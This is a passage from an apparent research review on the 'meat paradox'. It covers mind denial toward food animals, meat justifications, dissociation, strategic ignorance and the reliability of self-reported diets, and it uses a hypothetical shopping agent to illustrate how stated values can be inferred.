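2. Someone who thinks that cows can suffer, and who also thinks of herself as a good person, will therefore feel dissonance about eating one.
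3. She likes meat and intends to go on eating it, so she looks for a way to feel better that doesn't involve stopping.
4. People's estimates of animals' minds are flexible, so she lowers hers.
5. There now seems to be less suffering to object to. The discomfort fades, and she eats.

Bastian and Loughnan add that getting rid of the discomfort strengthens the commitment to eating meat, so the next steak is easier.

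This account makes predictions that a simpler one would not. People's estimates of an animal's mind should fall when they expect to eat the animal, not just when they think about it. Lowering the estimate should make them feel better. People who care about animals should also lower their estimates more than people who don't, because they have more discomfort to relieve.

### The original experiments

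In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, participants who had eaten dried beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general, and gave a cow lower moral status, than participants who had eaten dried nuts. Eating beef affected their ratings of the cow's mind only indirectly, through another variable in a statistical model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that eating meat lowers moral concern than that it lowers estimates of animals' minds.

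Bastian and colleagues examined beliefs about animals' minds more directly in three studies of students at an Australian university. In the first, 71 students rated 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, on ten mental capacities such as pain, fear, memory and planning. They also rated how willing they would be to eat each animal, how bad they would feel if they did, and how morally wrong it would be. After excluding eight vegetarians, the researchers found that animals rated higher for mind were rated less edible (r = −0.42). Students also expected to feel worse about eating these animals (r = 0.77) and thought it more wrong (r = 0.80).

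These correlations fit the first two steps of the account, but they would also appear if people preferred to eat animals they already thought had little mind.

In the second study, an experiment, 66 students who ate meat saw pictures of a cow and a sheep, both surrounded by grass. The text with the first picture said that the animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time grazing. The text with the second said that the animal would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets as meat. The animal bound for slaughter was the cow for some students and the sheep for the others. On a 7-point scale, the grazing animal scored 4.30 for mind and the animal bound for slaughter scored 4.08.

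The third study came closest to testing the motive. It began with 128 students, who learned that they might have to eat meat as part of research on "consumer behavior". They could instead spend 15 minutes crossing out the letter e in a passage. Eight declined to go on because they did not want to eat meat. The other 120 wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Some expected to eat the meat afterward and the others an apple.

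Each student rated the mind of a cow or a sheep at the start, then rated the other species while the experimenter went to fetch plates. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among students who expected to eat meat, but barely changed among those who expected an apple (4.40 to 4.38). Both groups had written the same kind of essay with the same food in view, so the difference must have come from what they expected to eat, or from chance.

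The evidence that denial made anyone feel better is weaker. Students who expected meat did not report a reliably worse mood than the others. Students whose ratings had fallen further reported slightly less negative feeling (r = −0.19), and Bastian and colleagues conclude that denial had relieved their discomfort. But the researchers did not control who lowered their ratings, and students who were untroubled from the start may have been more willing to give the animal a low score.

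### The replication

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the hypotheses and methods before data collection, which prevents researchers from adjusting the analysis until it gives the result they want.

The correlations across animals were close to the originals: −0.45 between mind and edibility, 0.80 between mind and feeling bad, and 0.83 between mind and moral wrongness. The plausible range for the first is wide (−0.69 to −0.12) because the analysis compares 32 animals, however many people take part.

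Jacobs and colleagues also compared participants with each other, which is more useful for learning what a particular person values. They averaged each participant's ratings over all the animals that person rated. Participants who saw more mind in animals were hardly any less willing to eat them (r = −0.06), but they expected to feel somewhat worse about it (r = 0.25) and thought it somewhat more wrong (r = 0.24). The −0.06 is probably a little too low, because each participant rated a random eight of the 32 animals and some got more appetizing sets than others. The sample also left out vegetarians, who might have strengthened the correlation. Even so, meat eaters who see more mind in animals seem to be about as willing to eat them as other meat eaters are, though more uneasy about it.

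In the experiment, participants again rated the animal bound for slaughter lower on mind, 4.66 against 4.81. The effect size (d) was 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original experiment.

Jacobs and colleagues did not try to replicate Bastian and colleagues' third study, the experiment with the roast meat and the apples. A public atlas of replications lists no other replication of Bastian and colleagues, so the evidence from that experiment still comes only from its original 120 students. The replication makes it much more credible that people see less mind in an animal when they read that it will become meat. It gives less support to the claim that they do so to feel comfortable eating meat.

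### How large the effect is

Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, ran two more experiments with Americans who ate meat. Participants first chose a meat dish to cook in the following week, so that they would be thinking about eating meat. They then rated a cow or a pig standing in a field and, separately, one going to slaughter. In the first experiment, a picture showed the slaughter. In the second, some participants saw that picture and others saw the animal in a field with a text about its coming slaughter.

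The table shows the average mind ratings in all these experiments, on scales from 1 to 7. For the third study by Bastian and colleagues, the columns compare ratings before and after the essay.

| Experiment | Grazing, or before | Slaughter, or after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 4.30 | 4.08 | 0.22 |
| Bastian and colleagues, third study, expecting meat | 4.31 | 4.03 | 0.28 |
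| Bastian and colleagues, third study, expecting an apple | 4.40 | 4.38 | 0.02 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 4.81 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, first experiment, picture of slaughter | 4.84 | 4.64 | 0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, second experiment, picture of slaughter | 4.94 | 4.76 | 0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, second experiment, text only | 5.01 | 4.97 | 0.04 |

The published effect sizes make these results look more different than they are. Tan and colleagues report d = 0.15 for their first experiment, half the figure Jacobs and colleagues report, although ratings dropped by slightly more points in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Judging by the reported figures, Jacobs and colleagues divided the drop by how much it varied from person to person, while Tan and colleagues divided it by the spread of the ratings. Calculated the second way, both effects are about 0.15.

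The text-only result is a discrepancy, because this version was the most like the original and its drop of 0.04 could easily be chance. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reminder has to be vivid enough to provoke a conflict. But Jacobs and colleagues found a drop with a text and an ordinary picture, in a sample about eight times as large, so the text may have an effect that varies with the setting. Tan and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Kunst and Hohle that found no effect on ratings of mind.

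In the original design, participants always rated the animal bound for slaughter second, and Jacobs and colleagues kept that order. People might give lower ratings the second time for an unrelated reason, such as boredom. Tan and colleagues varied the order in their first experiment and still found the drop, so boredom is unlikely to explain it.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. Chambers (2022), in *Does denial of animal minds explain the "meat paradox"?*, published reviewers' comments on the replication plan. One reviewer, Ben De Groeve, warned that asking participants to confirm what would happen to the grazing animal could help them guess the hypothesis, but Jacobs and colleagues kept the question. No participant in the third original study guessed its purpose when asked, which is another reason to repeat that study.

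A drop of a fifth of a point is a slight change of opinion. On average, participants in these experiments did not go from thinking that cows have minds to thinking that they don't. The scale also mixes pain and fear with capacities such as planning and imagination, so a participant could lower her average rating by deciding that cows don't plan much while remaining just as sure that they feel pain. This would fit with the survey by Anthis, in which a large majority credited farmed animals with humanlike pain.

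### Which comes first

The correlation between perceived mind and edibility has at least three possible explanations. People may see less mind in animals because they eat them, they may eat animals because they see less mind in them, or something else may affect both. A snail, for example, could seem mindless because it is so different from humans, whether or not people eat it.

The correlation may also depend on which animals the researchers choose. Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Images Database*, had 509 Portuguese participants rate pictures drawn from a set of 120 animals. Jacobs and colleagues report that this study found no link between edibility and the perceived capacity to think or feel, and they attribute the null result to an excess of mammals and birds. That explanation is not fully convincing, because 23 of their own 32 animals were mammals or birds. Florian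 Lange, whose review appears in Chambers (2024), *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*, asked whether the correlation would hold with 30 invertebrates, which is still unknown. Possidónio and colleagues did find that the perceived capacity to feel was among the main predictors of moral attitudes toward animals, along with cuteness, edibility and familiarity, so the first step of the proposed mechanism has better support than the link to eating.

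Comparing meat eaters with vegetarians also does not settle whether eating meat leads people to see less mind in animals or seeing less mind leads them to eat meat. Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues found in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern Towards a Broad Range* that vegetarians and vegans saw more mind than omnivores did in most categories of animal, not only in those that people commonly eat. If omnivores saw less mind in animals only to justify eating them, the gap should appear mostly for the animals they eat. The broader gap fits better with the idea that people give up meat because they already see more mind in animals generally, although giving up meat could also change how someone sees all animals.

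De Groeve notes in his review of the finished replication that meat eaters and vegetarians underestimated animals' minds to much the same degree in a 2023 study by Leach and colleagues. If that finding is right, much of the underestimate has some cause other than the wish to eat meat.

### Whether the word "food" is enough

Experiments avoid the problem of which way causation runs, since the researchers decide who reads about slaughter. But something other than discomfort could cause the drop in ratings. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, suspected that thinking of an animal as food might be enough to lower them, because it draws attention to tenderness and flavor and away from the animal's capacity to suffer.

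To test this, they needed an animal that their participants had no stake in eating. They told 80 Americans about Bennett's tree kangaroo, which lives in Papua New Guinea, a country that none of them had visited. Each participant read one of four versions:

- The tree kangaroo lives there in large numbers.
- It often dies when storms knock it out of trees.
- Local people collect the animals that storms have killed, and eat them.
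- Local people hunt it and eat it.

Participants who read that people eat the tree kangaroo thought it would suffer less if harmed than participants who did not read this. Estimates of its suffering did not reliably depend on whether the animal died or whether humans killed it. So reading that people eat the animal lowered the estimates, even though these participants had done nothing they needed to excuse.

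A defender of the motivational account can reply that most Americans eat some animals and may want to believe that food animals in general don't suffer much. Bratanova and colleagues themselves think that motive and label usually work together. They point out that if the label only shifted attention, people should also neglect irrelevant features such as the color of the animal's fur, and not just suffering, which is convenient to neglect.

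The apple group is the best evidence that labelling an animal as food doesn't fully explain why people see less mind in it. Those students wrote about cattle or sheep as meat, and their ratings hardly changed. This result also counts against two explanations that Bastian and colleagues considered: that people see less mind in anything they think of as an object for use, or in anything that comes to harm. However, everyone already knows that cows are food, so writing about it may have had little further effect, whereas the label would be new information about an unfamiliar tree kangaroo.

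The apple group is also a problem for the motivational account. In the second study, reading about slaughter was enough to lower meat eaters' ratings, but in the third, writing about meat production was not enough to lower the apple group's. Bastian and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the second study used harsher words, such as "killed" and "butchered", and because getting an apple instead of meat gave students a momentary escape. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the result was known.

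### Who denies minds

If mind denial relieves a conflict between liking meat and caring about animals, people who feel strongly about both should do it most. Tan and colleagues tested this by measuring dozens of traits and attitudes, and found little support for the part about concern. Agreeableness and compassion did not predict how far participants' ratings fell in either experiment, nor did empathy or solidarity with animals in the first. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who care a great deal may remain conflicted, or may resolve the conflict by giving up meat, which would have kept them out of the sample.

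Commitment to eating meat did predict stronger denial in the second experiment, as the account implies it should, but not in the first. Seven traits, including intellect, emotional volatility and conservatism, predicted denial in the first experiment. The second measured six of them again, and none predicted denial in its main analysis. The first experiment tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of its findings were probably due to chance. Tan and colleagues think openness, which is closely related to intellect, is the most promising trait because some version of it predicted weaker denial in both experiments.

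Denial was correlated with feeling better in the second experiment (a coefficient of 0.20) but not reliably in the first.

Recent research does not make up for the missing replication. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026) showed 1,094 people videos of a wobbling gelatin robot that either talked or babbled like a baby. How much mind people saw in the robot was not significantly related to their reluctance to eat it or to the guilt they expected to feel. This is weak evidence against the second step of the mechanism, that eating something with a mind is uncomfortable, because nobody ate anything and viewers presumably knew that gelatin doesn't suffer, whatever ratings they gave it.

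### Beliefs that come from the behavior

Suppose Maria tells her shopping agent, which knows she buys beef, that cows don't feel much. Her statement and her purchases both suggest that she gives cows little weight. But if she thinks cows don't feel much partly because she eats beef, an agent that treats the two as independent is partly counting the same evidence twice.

A made-up calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether Maria's concern for cows is low or high. It judges that she would be three times as likely to buy beef, and three times as likely to say that cows don't feel much, if her concern were low rather than high. If it treats the purchase and the remark as independent evidence, it multiplies the two ratios and gets odds of 9 to 1 for low concern. But if anyone who eats as much beef as Maria would say the same thing whatever their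 level of concern, the remark adds no evidence, and the odds remain at 3 to 1 from the purchase alone.

The right answer is somewhere in between, but the experiments don't show where, because they measure only the effect of a single reminder or a single expected meal, which is very small. Bastian and colleagues think that repeated conflicts over a lifetime could change how a person habitually sees the animals she eats, until she has little conflict left to resolve. That would be a much larger effect, but researchers can't randomly assign people to eat meat for decades to test it.

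The effect may be reversible. Veganuary, a campaign that asks people to go vegan for January, describes research in which its participants viewed meat less favorably after a month without it. Natalia Lawrence, one of the researchers, suggests that they may no longer have needed to suppress their negative feelings. However, the participants had chosen to take part, and the change was in their view of meat, not in their estimates of animals' minds.

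If the motivational account is right, a low estimate of cows' minds could be a sign of concern, because someone who didn't care whether cows suffer would have no reason to play down their capacity to suffer. But Tan and colleagues found no tendency for people who care more to deny animals' minds more, so an agent should not rely on this inference. It also shouldn't take Maria's remark as a plain report of how little cows matter to her. The agent can look up the evidence on whether cows feel pain, but it needs to learn from Maria how much their pain would matter to her if they do. Her answer may also have adapted to what she eats. Asking vegetarians instead would not provide a neutral standard, because, as Jacobs and colleagues note, they may have a motive to see more mind in animals.

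## Justifying meat and keeping the animal out of mind

Few meat eaters defend eating meat by saying that animals have little mind. In *Rationalizing meat consumption*, Piazza, Ruby and colleagues (2015) asked 176 American students who ate meat to give three reasons why doing so is OK. Claims that animals are inferior were rare enough to go into a miscellaneous category with appeals to dietary freedom and the availability of meat. The whole category made up 12% of the answers. Most answers were that meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice, justifications that psychologists call the 4Ns.

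### From three Ns to four

The psychologist Melanie Joy described the first three justifications, that eating meat is natural, normal and necessary, in her 2010 book *Why We Love Dogs, Eat Pigs, and Wear Cows*. She calls the belief system behind meat eating "carnism". In her view, eating certain animals rests on beliefs just as vegetarianism does, but these beliefs are so widely shared that people rarely notice them. Families, media, religions and public organizations teach the three justifications, which eases the guilt that people might otherwise feel. Joy points out that people once defended slavery and male-only voting in the same three ways, which is a reason to check the claims but doesn't make them false.

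Piazza and colleagues added "nice" because enjoyment is one of the main obstacles to giving up meat. In the first two of their six studies, they collected justifications from the students and from 107 American adults online.

| Justification | Students | Online adults | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 36% | 42% | "Our bodies need the protein" |
| Natural | 17% | 23% | "Humans are carnivores" |
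| Nice | 18% | 16% | "It tastes good" |
| Normal | 12% | 10% | "I was raised eating meat" |

Together the 4Ns covered 83% of the students' answers and 91% of the adults', but the categories are broad. "Necessary" includes controlling animal numbers and protecting the economy, and "natural" includes human dominion over animals.

Only 3% of the students' answers and 1% of the adults' mentioned humane slaughter or treatment. Most Americans choose something close to the humane-use view when a pollster offers it, but hardly anyone in these studies brought it up unprompted. Many people may accept this view without relying on it when they decide what to eat.

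For the other four studies, Piazza and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with four statements for each N, such as "Human beings need to eat meat". In the third study, 171 people at an Australian university rated the statements from 1 to 7. Omnivores averaged 4.06, people who ate only some kinds of meat 2.58, and vegetarians and vegans 1.82. The omnivores' average is almost exactly at the neutral midpoint of 4, so the typical omnivore in this group did not strongly defend eating meat. People who agreed more with the 4Ns felt moral concern for fewer animals (r = −0.47) and saw less mind in a cow (r = −0.37). But a third of the participants were vegetarians or vegans, so these correlations partly reflect differences between dietary groups.

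The fourth study, of 192 Americans who were not vegetarians, better shows how meat eaters differ from one another. Their agreement with the 4Ns had no reliable link to choosing food for the sake of animal welfare (r = −0.10). In the last study, 236 Americans reported what they ate. Those who agreed more with the 4Ns ate beef and chicken on more days of the week (r = 0.44 and 0.41) and were much more committed to eating meat (r = 0.85).

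Sayat and Bozo found similar links among 520 people in Türkiye, most of them undergraduates. People who agreed more with the 4Ns again tended to eat more meat (r = 0.45). Sayat and Bozo tried adding statements suited to Turkish life, including "Guest tables must include a meat dish" for "normal" and "Meat dishes are a source of healing" for "necessary", but dropped these two because neither fitted its category cleanly. "Meat is delicious" grouped with the "normal" statements instead of the "nice" ones. So did "It is only natural to eat meat", perhaps because Turkish speakers often use the words for "natural" and "normal" interchangeably. The categories overlap so much that it would be risky to infer much from which N a person picks. More religious participants agreed more with the 4Ns but did not eat more meat, so stronger agreement with the justifications does not always go with higher meat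 consumption.

### Reasons and rationalizations

Piazza and colleagues call the 4Ns rationalizations. A justification is a rationalization if someone adopts it to defend what she was going to do anyway. This is separate from whether the justification is good, since people can be sincerely persuaded by bad arguments and can adopt good ones after they have already decided.

The claim that people need to eat meat is factual, and anyone can check it. Piazza and colleagues cite the American Dietetic Association, among others, as evidence that people can get enough protein without meat. So the claim is false in general, though it may be true of someone with an unusual medical condition or little access to other food. A person who wrongly believes that she needs meat may still eat it for that reason.

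The "Nice" justification refers to a real benefit, and there is little doubt that pleasure motivates people. Whether the pleasure outweighs the harm to the animal is open to dispute. Piazza and colleagues consider "Nice" a very weak moral defense and compare it to arguing that men should keep their privileges because they enjoy them. They acknowledge that the comparison works only for someone who gives some weight to animals' suffering.

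"Normal" describes what other people do, which does not show that they are right. But it can point to a real reason, since refusing a host's roast may cause offense. "Natural" needs a further premise, that what is natural is acceptable, and few people would apply that premise to disease. In the Australian study, vegetarians and vegans agreed with "natural" more than with the other Ns, though on average they still disagreed with it. They can accept that our ancestors ate meat without accepting that this justifies eating it now.

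We can tell a reason from a rationalization by checking whether the behavior depends on the belief or the belief depends on the behavior. Suppose Maria says that she eats meat because she needs the protein. If this is her reason, she should become more willing to eat beans once a doctor she trusts tells her that they would give her enough protein. If it is a rationalization, her belief should weaken once meat becomes so expensive that she rarely buys it, even though the price of meat has no effect on how much protein she needs.

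A researcher could therefore test whether changing people's beliefs changes what they eat, or the reverse. Neither experiment would be conclusive about Maria, because she might have several reasons for eating meat, each enough on its own, or might keep eating it from habit after losing her original reason.

Piazza and colleagues ran neither kind of experiment, but they acknowledge that their studies are correlational and suggest both kinds. We would expect the 4Ns and meat eating to be linked whichever causes the other, since people who think they need meat will eat it, and people who want to eat it may persuade themselves that they need it.

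Their evidence about guilt has the same problem. The fifth study, of 215 Americans, left out omnivores who had no concerns about eating animal products. Among the 57 omnivores who remained, those who agreed more with the 4Ns felt less guilty (r = −0.40). There was no such link in the whole sample, which was mostly people who ate little or no meat. Piazza and colleagues conclude that the 4Ns relieve guilt. They may, but a sincere reason for eating meat would relieve guilt too. The link could also arise because people who see nothing wrong with eating meat already feel little guilt and agree with the 4Ns for that reason.

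The best sign of rationalization is that people tend to accept or reject all four Ns together. In the last study, correlations between the scores for the four Ns ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. Whether the human body needs meat has little to do with how good a steak tastes, so people who judged each claim on its merits would often accept one and reject the other. Piazza and colleagues attribute the pattern to myside bias, the tendency to favor what supports one's own position, and vegetarians seem to have it too. However, every statement in the questionnaire favors meat, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will also score high on all four.

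"Necessary" was the most common justification when people used their own words, but participants in the last study agreed with it least (4.16, compared with 5.02 for "nice"). People may offer the defense that sounds best rather than the one that matters most to them. The question's wording may also have influenced their answers, because explaining why meat is "OK" requires a moral justification, and pleasure is a weak one. In either case, counting people's justifications probably understates how much they care about taste.

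### Meat without the animal

People don't need to justify eating an animal if they don't think of the meat as an animal. Psychologists call this dissociation. Kunst and Hohle (2016), in *Meat eaters by dissociation*, tested whether reminders of the animal make people feel more empathy for it and less willing to eat the meat. The last column of the table is in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics.

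| Reminder and comparison | Participants | Empathy | Willingness to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole raw chicken, not minced | 288 Norwegians | Higher | — |
| Roast pig with its head, not without | 168 Americans | Higher | Down by 0.6 |
| The same roast, new participants | 101 Americans | Higher | Down by 0.6 |
| Lamb chop advertisement with a live lamb, not without | 187 Americans | Higher | Down by 0.5 |
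| Cows "killed" or "slaughtered", not "harvested" | 292 Americans | No difference | — |
| Menu with "cow" and "pig", not "beef" and "pork" | 190 Americans | Higher | Down by 0.5 |

These effects on how people said they felt about eating a dish were moderate, and nobody ate anything. The pig's head and the live lamb did not change how much mind participants saw in the animal, so dissociation seems to work differently from mind denial. The lamb put off only people who said they generally try, at least somewhat, not to connect meat with animals.

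In the second pig experiment and the menu experiment, disgust accounted for about as much of the lost appetite as empathy did, so concern for animals was only part of the cause. Seeing a pig's face on the plate can repel someone who doesn't care about pigs, and the word "cow" may put people off partly because it is unusual on a menu.

The main result has replicated well. *Meat eaters by dissociation*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, lists one successful replication from 2019. Benningstad, Rothgerber and Kunst also repeated the pig experiment with 628 Americans in *Development of the Passive and Active Meat-Animal Dissociation Scale (MADS)* (2024), and the pig's head again lowered willingness to eat the meat by about half a standard deviation.

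How meat is cut may matter less than whether the animal's head is present. *A Matter of Preparation* (Buttlar, Hahn and Chambon, 2025) analyzed ratings from 1,189 American omnivores, who each saw one picture of a meat dish. People felt less compassion when the meat was chopped or minced than when it was a whole cut, but they didn't want to eat it more. Cooked meat aroused less compassion and disgust than raw meat, and people wanted it more, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the animal. The compassion question also didn't specify whom the compassion was for, and people who reported more of it tended to want the dish more.

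### Not thinking and trying not to think

Benningstad and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dissociation. A passive dissociator seldom thinks of animals when she eats meat, perhaps because nothing in the shop or on the packaging reminds her of them. An active dissociator pushes the thought away. One statement for the active kind describes having to suppress the thought of meat's animal origin to eat it.

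In a study of 300 Americans who ate meat, people's scores for justifying meat did not predict their scores for keeping the animal out of mind, and the two scores had nearly opposite correlations with signs of concern.

| | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy for others in general | −0.23 | 0.22 |
| Wanting to eat less meat for animals' sake | −0.39 | 0.32 |
| Vegetarian or vegan meals per week | −0.27 | 0.12 |

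"I don't think about the animal" can mean nearly opposite things, depending on whether avoiding the thought takes effort. But the correlations are modest, and someone who makes that effort could still have little empathy.

Suppressing the thought does not seem to make people comfortable. Benningstad and colleagues also surveyed 231 people who worked in the meat industry. Those who actively dissociated reported more stress at work (r = 0.36) and a stronger wish to leave (r = 0.26). They may suppress the thought because the work bothers them, or suppressing it may add to their stress.

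People can also avoid learning about the animal, which psychologists call willful or strategic ignorance. Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022) found that people committed to eating meat avoided information about the minds of food animals but not about those of companion animals. So they were avoiding information that bore on what they ate, not just showing a general lack of interest in animals' minds.

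Faunalytics' *Meat Eating And Strategic Ignorance* describes research by Onwezen and van der Weele that separates consumers who don't care how farmers treat animals from those who care but choose to ignore the problem. Both groups can look indifferent from the outside. Van der Weele and Ruissen (2013) interviewed 15 consumers about what they did and did not want to know about food, including fast-growing chickens and antibiotics on farms. They argue that strategic ignorance hides some of the public's ambivalence about meat.

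This makes avoidance ambiguous evidence of what someone values. Suppose Maria sees an article about caged hens and decides not to read it. If she didn't care about hens, she would have little to fear from the article, though she might expect it to be gruesome or dull. But she also chose to keep buying cheap eggs without finding out whether she should stop. Her decision suggests that she has some concern for hens but doesn't want to act on it. It also makes her purchases harder to interpret, because she isn't an informed buyer and her ignorance is partly her own doing.

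Maria may be avoiding the article only to spare herself distress, expecting to buy the same eggs whatever she reads. Or she may expect it to persuade her to switch, and not want that. Her shopping agent could find out which by offering to read about the farms and choose the eggs for her without telling her the details. If she gladly accepts, she probably wanted to avoid the details. If she refuses, she may not want her choice of eggs to change, or she may just not want to pay more.

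## What people say they eat and what they eat

Researchers usually learn what people eat by asking them, just as they learn what people think of animals. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* cites a review of experiments on eating less meat. Fewer than 1% of those experiments observed whether participants avoided meat, about 67% asked what participants intended or were willing to do, and the rest relied on participants' reports of their own behavior.

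### Four ways of recording a diet

| Instrument | What it records | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | The label a person chooses, such as "vegetarian" | People use the same label for different diets |
| Food-frequency questionnaire | How often a person ate certain foods over weeks or months | People guess, and the list may omit foods |
| 24-hour recall | Everything a person ate the day before | The day may not be typical |
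| Purchase scanner | Packaged groceries that a household bought | It misses restaurant meals and who ate what |

Food-frequency questionnaires cover a long period, but few people remember how often they ate pork last month. For *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) adapted a questionnaire from the US National Cancer Institute. Earlier versions agreed fairly well with 24-hour recalls on dairy (a correlation of about 0.75) but less well on meat and eggs (about 0.50).

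A 24-hour recall relies less on memory, but two days are a small sample of anyone's diet. Storz, Huber and Koeder (2026), in *A US‐Based Epidemiological Analysis Reveals Large Discordance*, analyzed two days of recalls from each of 15,489 people who took part in NHANES, a US government health survey, between 2007 and 2010. On the first day 14.3% reported eating no meat or fish, and on the second day 13.4%, but only 4% reported eating none on both. If everyone were equally likely to skip meat and fish on any given day, 1.9% would skip them on both days by chance (0.143 × 0.134). Many of the 4% were therefore probably meat eaters who happened to have two meatless days.

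Two other errors can affect any method that participants know about. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. According to *Digital and Technology-Enabled Approaches in Dietary Assessment*, it usually leads people to underreport foods they consider undesirable. Reactivity bias occurs when people change what they eat because they know they must record it. They tend to eat less and choose healthier food, so a food diary can be misleading about other weeks even if it is accurate for the week it covers.

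### Vegetarians who report eating meat

NHANES interviewers also asked people whether they considered themselves vegetarian, without defining the word, and 2.2% said yes. Several researchers have compared these answers with the recalls. Faunalytics' *Who Are The Vegetarians?* reports the result of an analysis by Juan and colleagues, and Faunalytics published its own analysis in a second part. Besides the analysis by Storz and colleagues, the most recent is *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes*, by Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues (2026).

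| Analysis | Recall days | Self-described vegetarians who reported meat or fish |
|---|---|---|
| Juan and colleagues | First only | 48% |
| Faunalytics | Both | About 57% |
| Storz and colleagues | Both | 50% |
| Ghoreishi and colleagues | One or both, adults only | 68% |

The 68% is probably too high because it appears to come from raw counts. Some groups were more likely than others to be selected for the survey, so researchers weight the answers to match the population. In Storz and colleagues' sample, 212 of the 327 self-described vegetarians (65%) reported eating meat or fish, but the weighted figure was 50%.

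Haddad and Tanzman (2003), in *What do vegetarians in the United States eat?*, found a similar mismatch in a 1990s survey of 13,313 people. Self-described vegetarians who reported eating no meat in two days of dietary recalls made up 0.9% of the population, close to the 1.1% that Storz and colleagues found for 2007 to 2010. Even these figures probably include people who ate meat on other days. Faunalytics mentions an analysis by Šimčikas and Burdon that also used a question about eating fish or shellfish in the past 30 days, which again cut the estimated number of vegetarians by about half.

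In polls, 5% of Americans describe themselves as vegetarian, but the true share is probably lower because some of them eat meat. Those who also care about animals make the meat paradox slightly more common than the polls suggest.

The label is still informative. In the data that Storz and colleagues used, half of the self-described vegetarians reported no meat or fish on either day, compared with about 3% of everyone else. And vegetarians are so rare that if just over 1% of meat eaters called themselves vegetarian by mistake, they would make up about half of all self-described vegetarians. Faunalytics found that the self-described vegetarians who reported meat ate only about a quarter less of it than the population as a whole, so many of them were probably not vegetarians in any ordinary sense.

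The Dutch vegetarians in *The Netherlands Cohort Study* came closer to eating a vegetarian diet. On a food-frequency questionnaire, half of them also reported eating meat, but only about as much as people who ate it one day a week.

In *Gene-vegetarianism interactions in calcium, estimated glomerular filtration rate, and testosterone* (2024), Francis, Westerman and colleagues used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. In each of its surveys, only 10% to 14% of those who said they routinely followed a vegetarian or vegan diet also reported eating meat or fish the day before. Both questions were in the same survey, which may have prompted people to make their answers agree. Among the 370 people who took all five surveys over about three years and called themselves vegetarian at least once, only 45% did so every time.

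Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2019), in *When vegetarians eat meat*, asked 243 American vegetarians and vegans whether they had eaten meat since adopting the diet, and 51% said they had. This is a much weaker test than a dietary recall, since one slice of turkey in ten years counts. Of the 63 people who gave a reason for eating meat, 22 wanted to keep a social occasion running smoothly, while only nine mentioned a craving or the taste. One woman eats a little meat when a host has cooked it for her, because she would dislike being rude more than she dislikes eating it. Her lapse shows that she ranks politeness above avoiding meat in that situation, but she still holds both values.

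### People who say they are cutting down

Many more people say they are eating less meat than say they have given it up. In a 2015 survey described in *Reducing meat consumption in the USA*, 66% of American adults said they had cut down on at least one kind of meat in the previous three years. In *Evolving Appetites*, the share of meat eaters in four European countries who said they had eaten less red meat in the previous six months ranged from 50% in Spain to 58% in France.

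These claims are weaker than they sound, because the American researchers counted people as reducers even if they ate more of another kind of meat. Of those who had cut back on red and processed meat, 37% said they were eating more poultry or seafood. Someone who replaces beef with chicken may be protecting her heart, but she will eat more animals because chickens are much smaller than cows.

"Flexitarian", a label for people who eat meat but limit it, is just as loose. Wendler, Sundet and Volden, in *Who are we talking about when we talk about flexitarians?*, note that researchers don't agree on a definition. Bayudan, Deltomme and colleagues (2025), in *I eat, therefore I am?*, surveyed 5,870 people in ten European countries. They found that flexitarians ate more plant-based substitutes than omnivores but similar amounts of animal products. About 34% of the flexitarians ate like typical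 omnivores, and about 29% of the omnivores ate like typical flexitarians.

*Tell me what you eat*, from Wageningen University & Research, reports that almost 20% of self-described meat eaters in a Dutch study ate meat at dinner three days a week or less. So Maria, who eats meat at nine dinners in ten, might call herself a flexitarian while a neighbor who eats half as much calls himself a meat eater.

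Someone who has actually cut down on meat may have done so for reasons unrelated to animals. *Flexitarian eating explained*, from the British farming body AHDB, puts 9.4% of consumers in Britain in a group that limits meat because of its cost and 14% in a group that limits it for other reasons.

Mathur and colleagues tested whether people who say they will eat fewer animal products go on to do so. They showed some Americans a 20-minute documentary about the health, environmental and animal-welfare reasons to cut down, and showed others an unrelated talk. In one experiment with 300 people, 68% of those who had just seen the documentary said they would cut down in the next week, compared with 20% of the others.

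In another experiment, with 649 people, the researchers waited 12 days before asking about diet in what looked like a separate study. The documentary group reported eating only a third of an ounce less meat and other animal products per week than the other group, with a plausible range from about six ounces less to five and a half ounces more. A third experiment, which added pledges and reminders, also found no clear reduction, though only a third of participants completed it.

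Participants may have meant what they said and not followed through, or they may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check for the second problem, Mathur and colleagues also asked the 300 people, right after the video, what they had eaten in the previous week, which the documentary couldn't have changed. Those who had seen the documentary reported about four ounces less than the others. Social desirability bias would produce a difference in that direction, but this one could easily be chance.

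### What households buy

Barcode records of grocery purchases don't depend on how people remember their meals or describe themselves. In the third chapter of the dissertation *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, Woolley (2026) and two coauthors followed the grocery purchases of a panel of 40,000 to 60,000 American households from 2004 to 2020. They identified meat products with a machine-learning classifier, which was 98.9% accurate at determining whether a household's recorded purchases included any meat.

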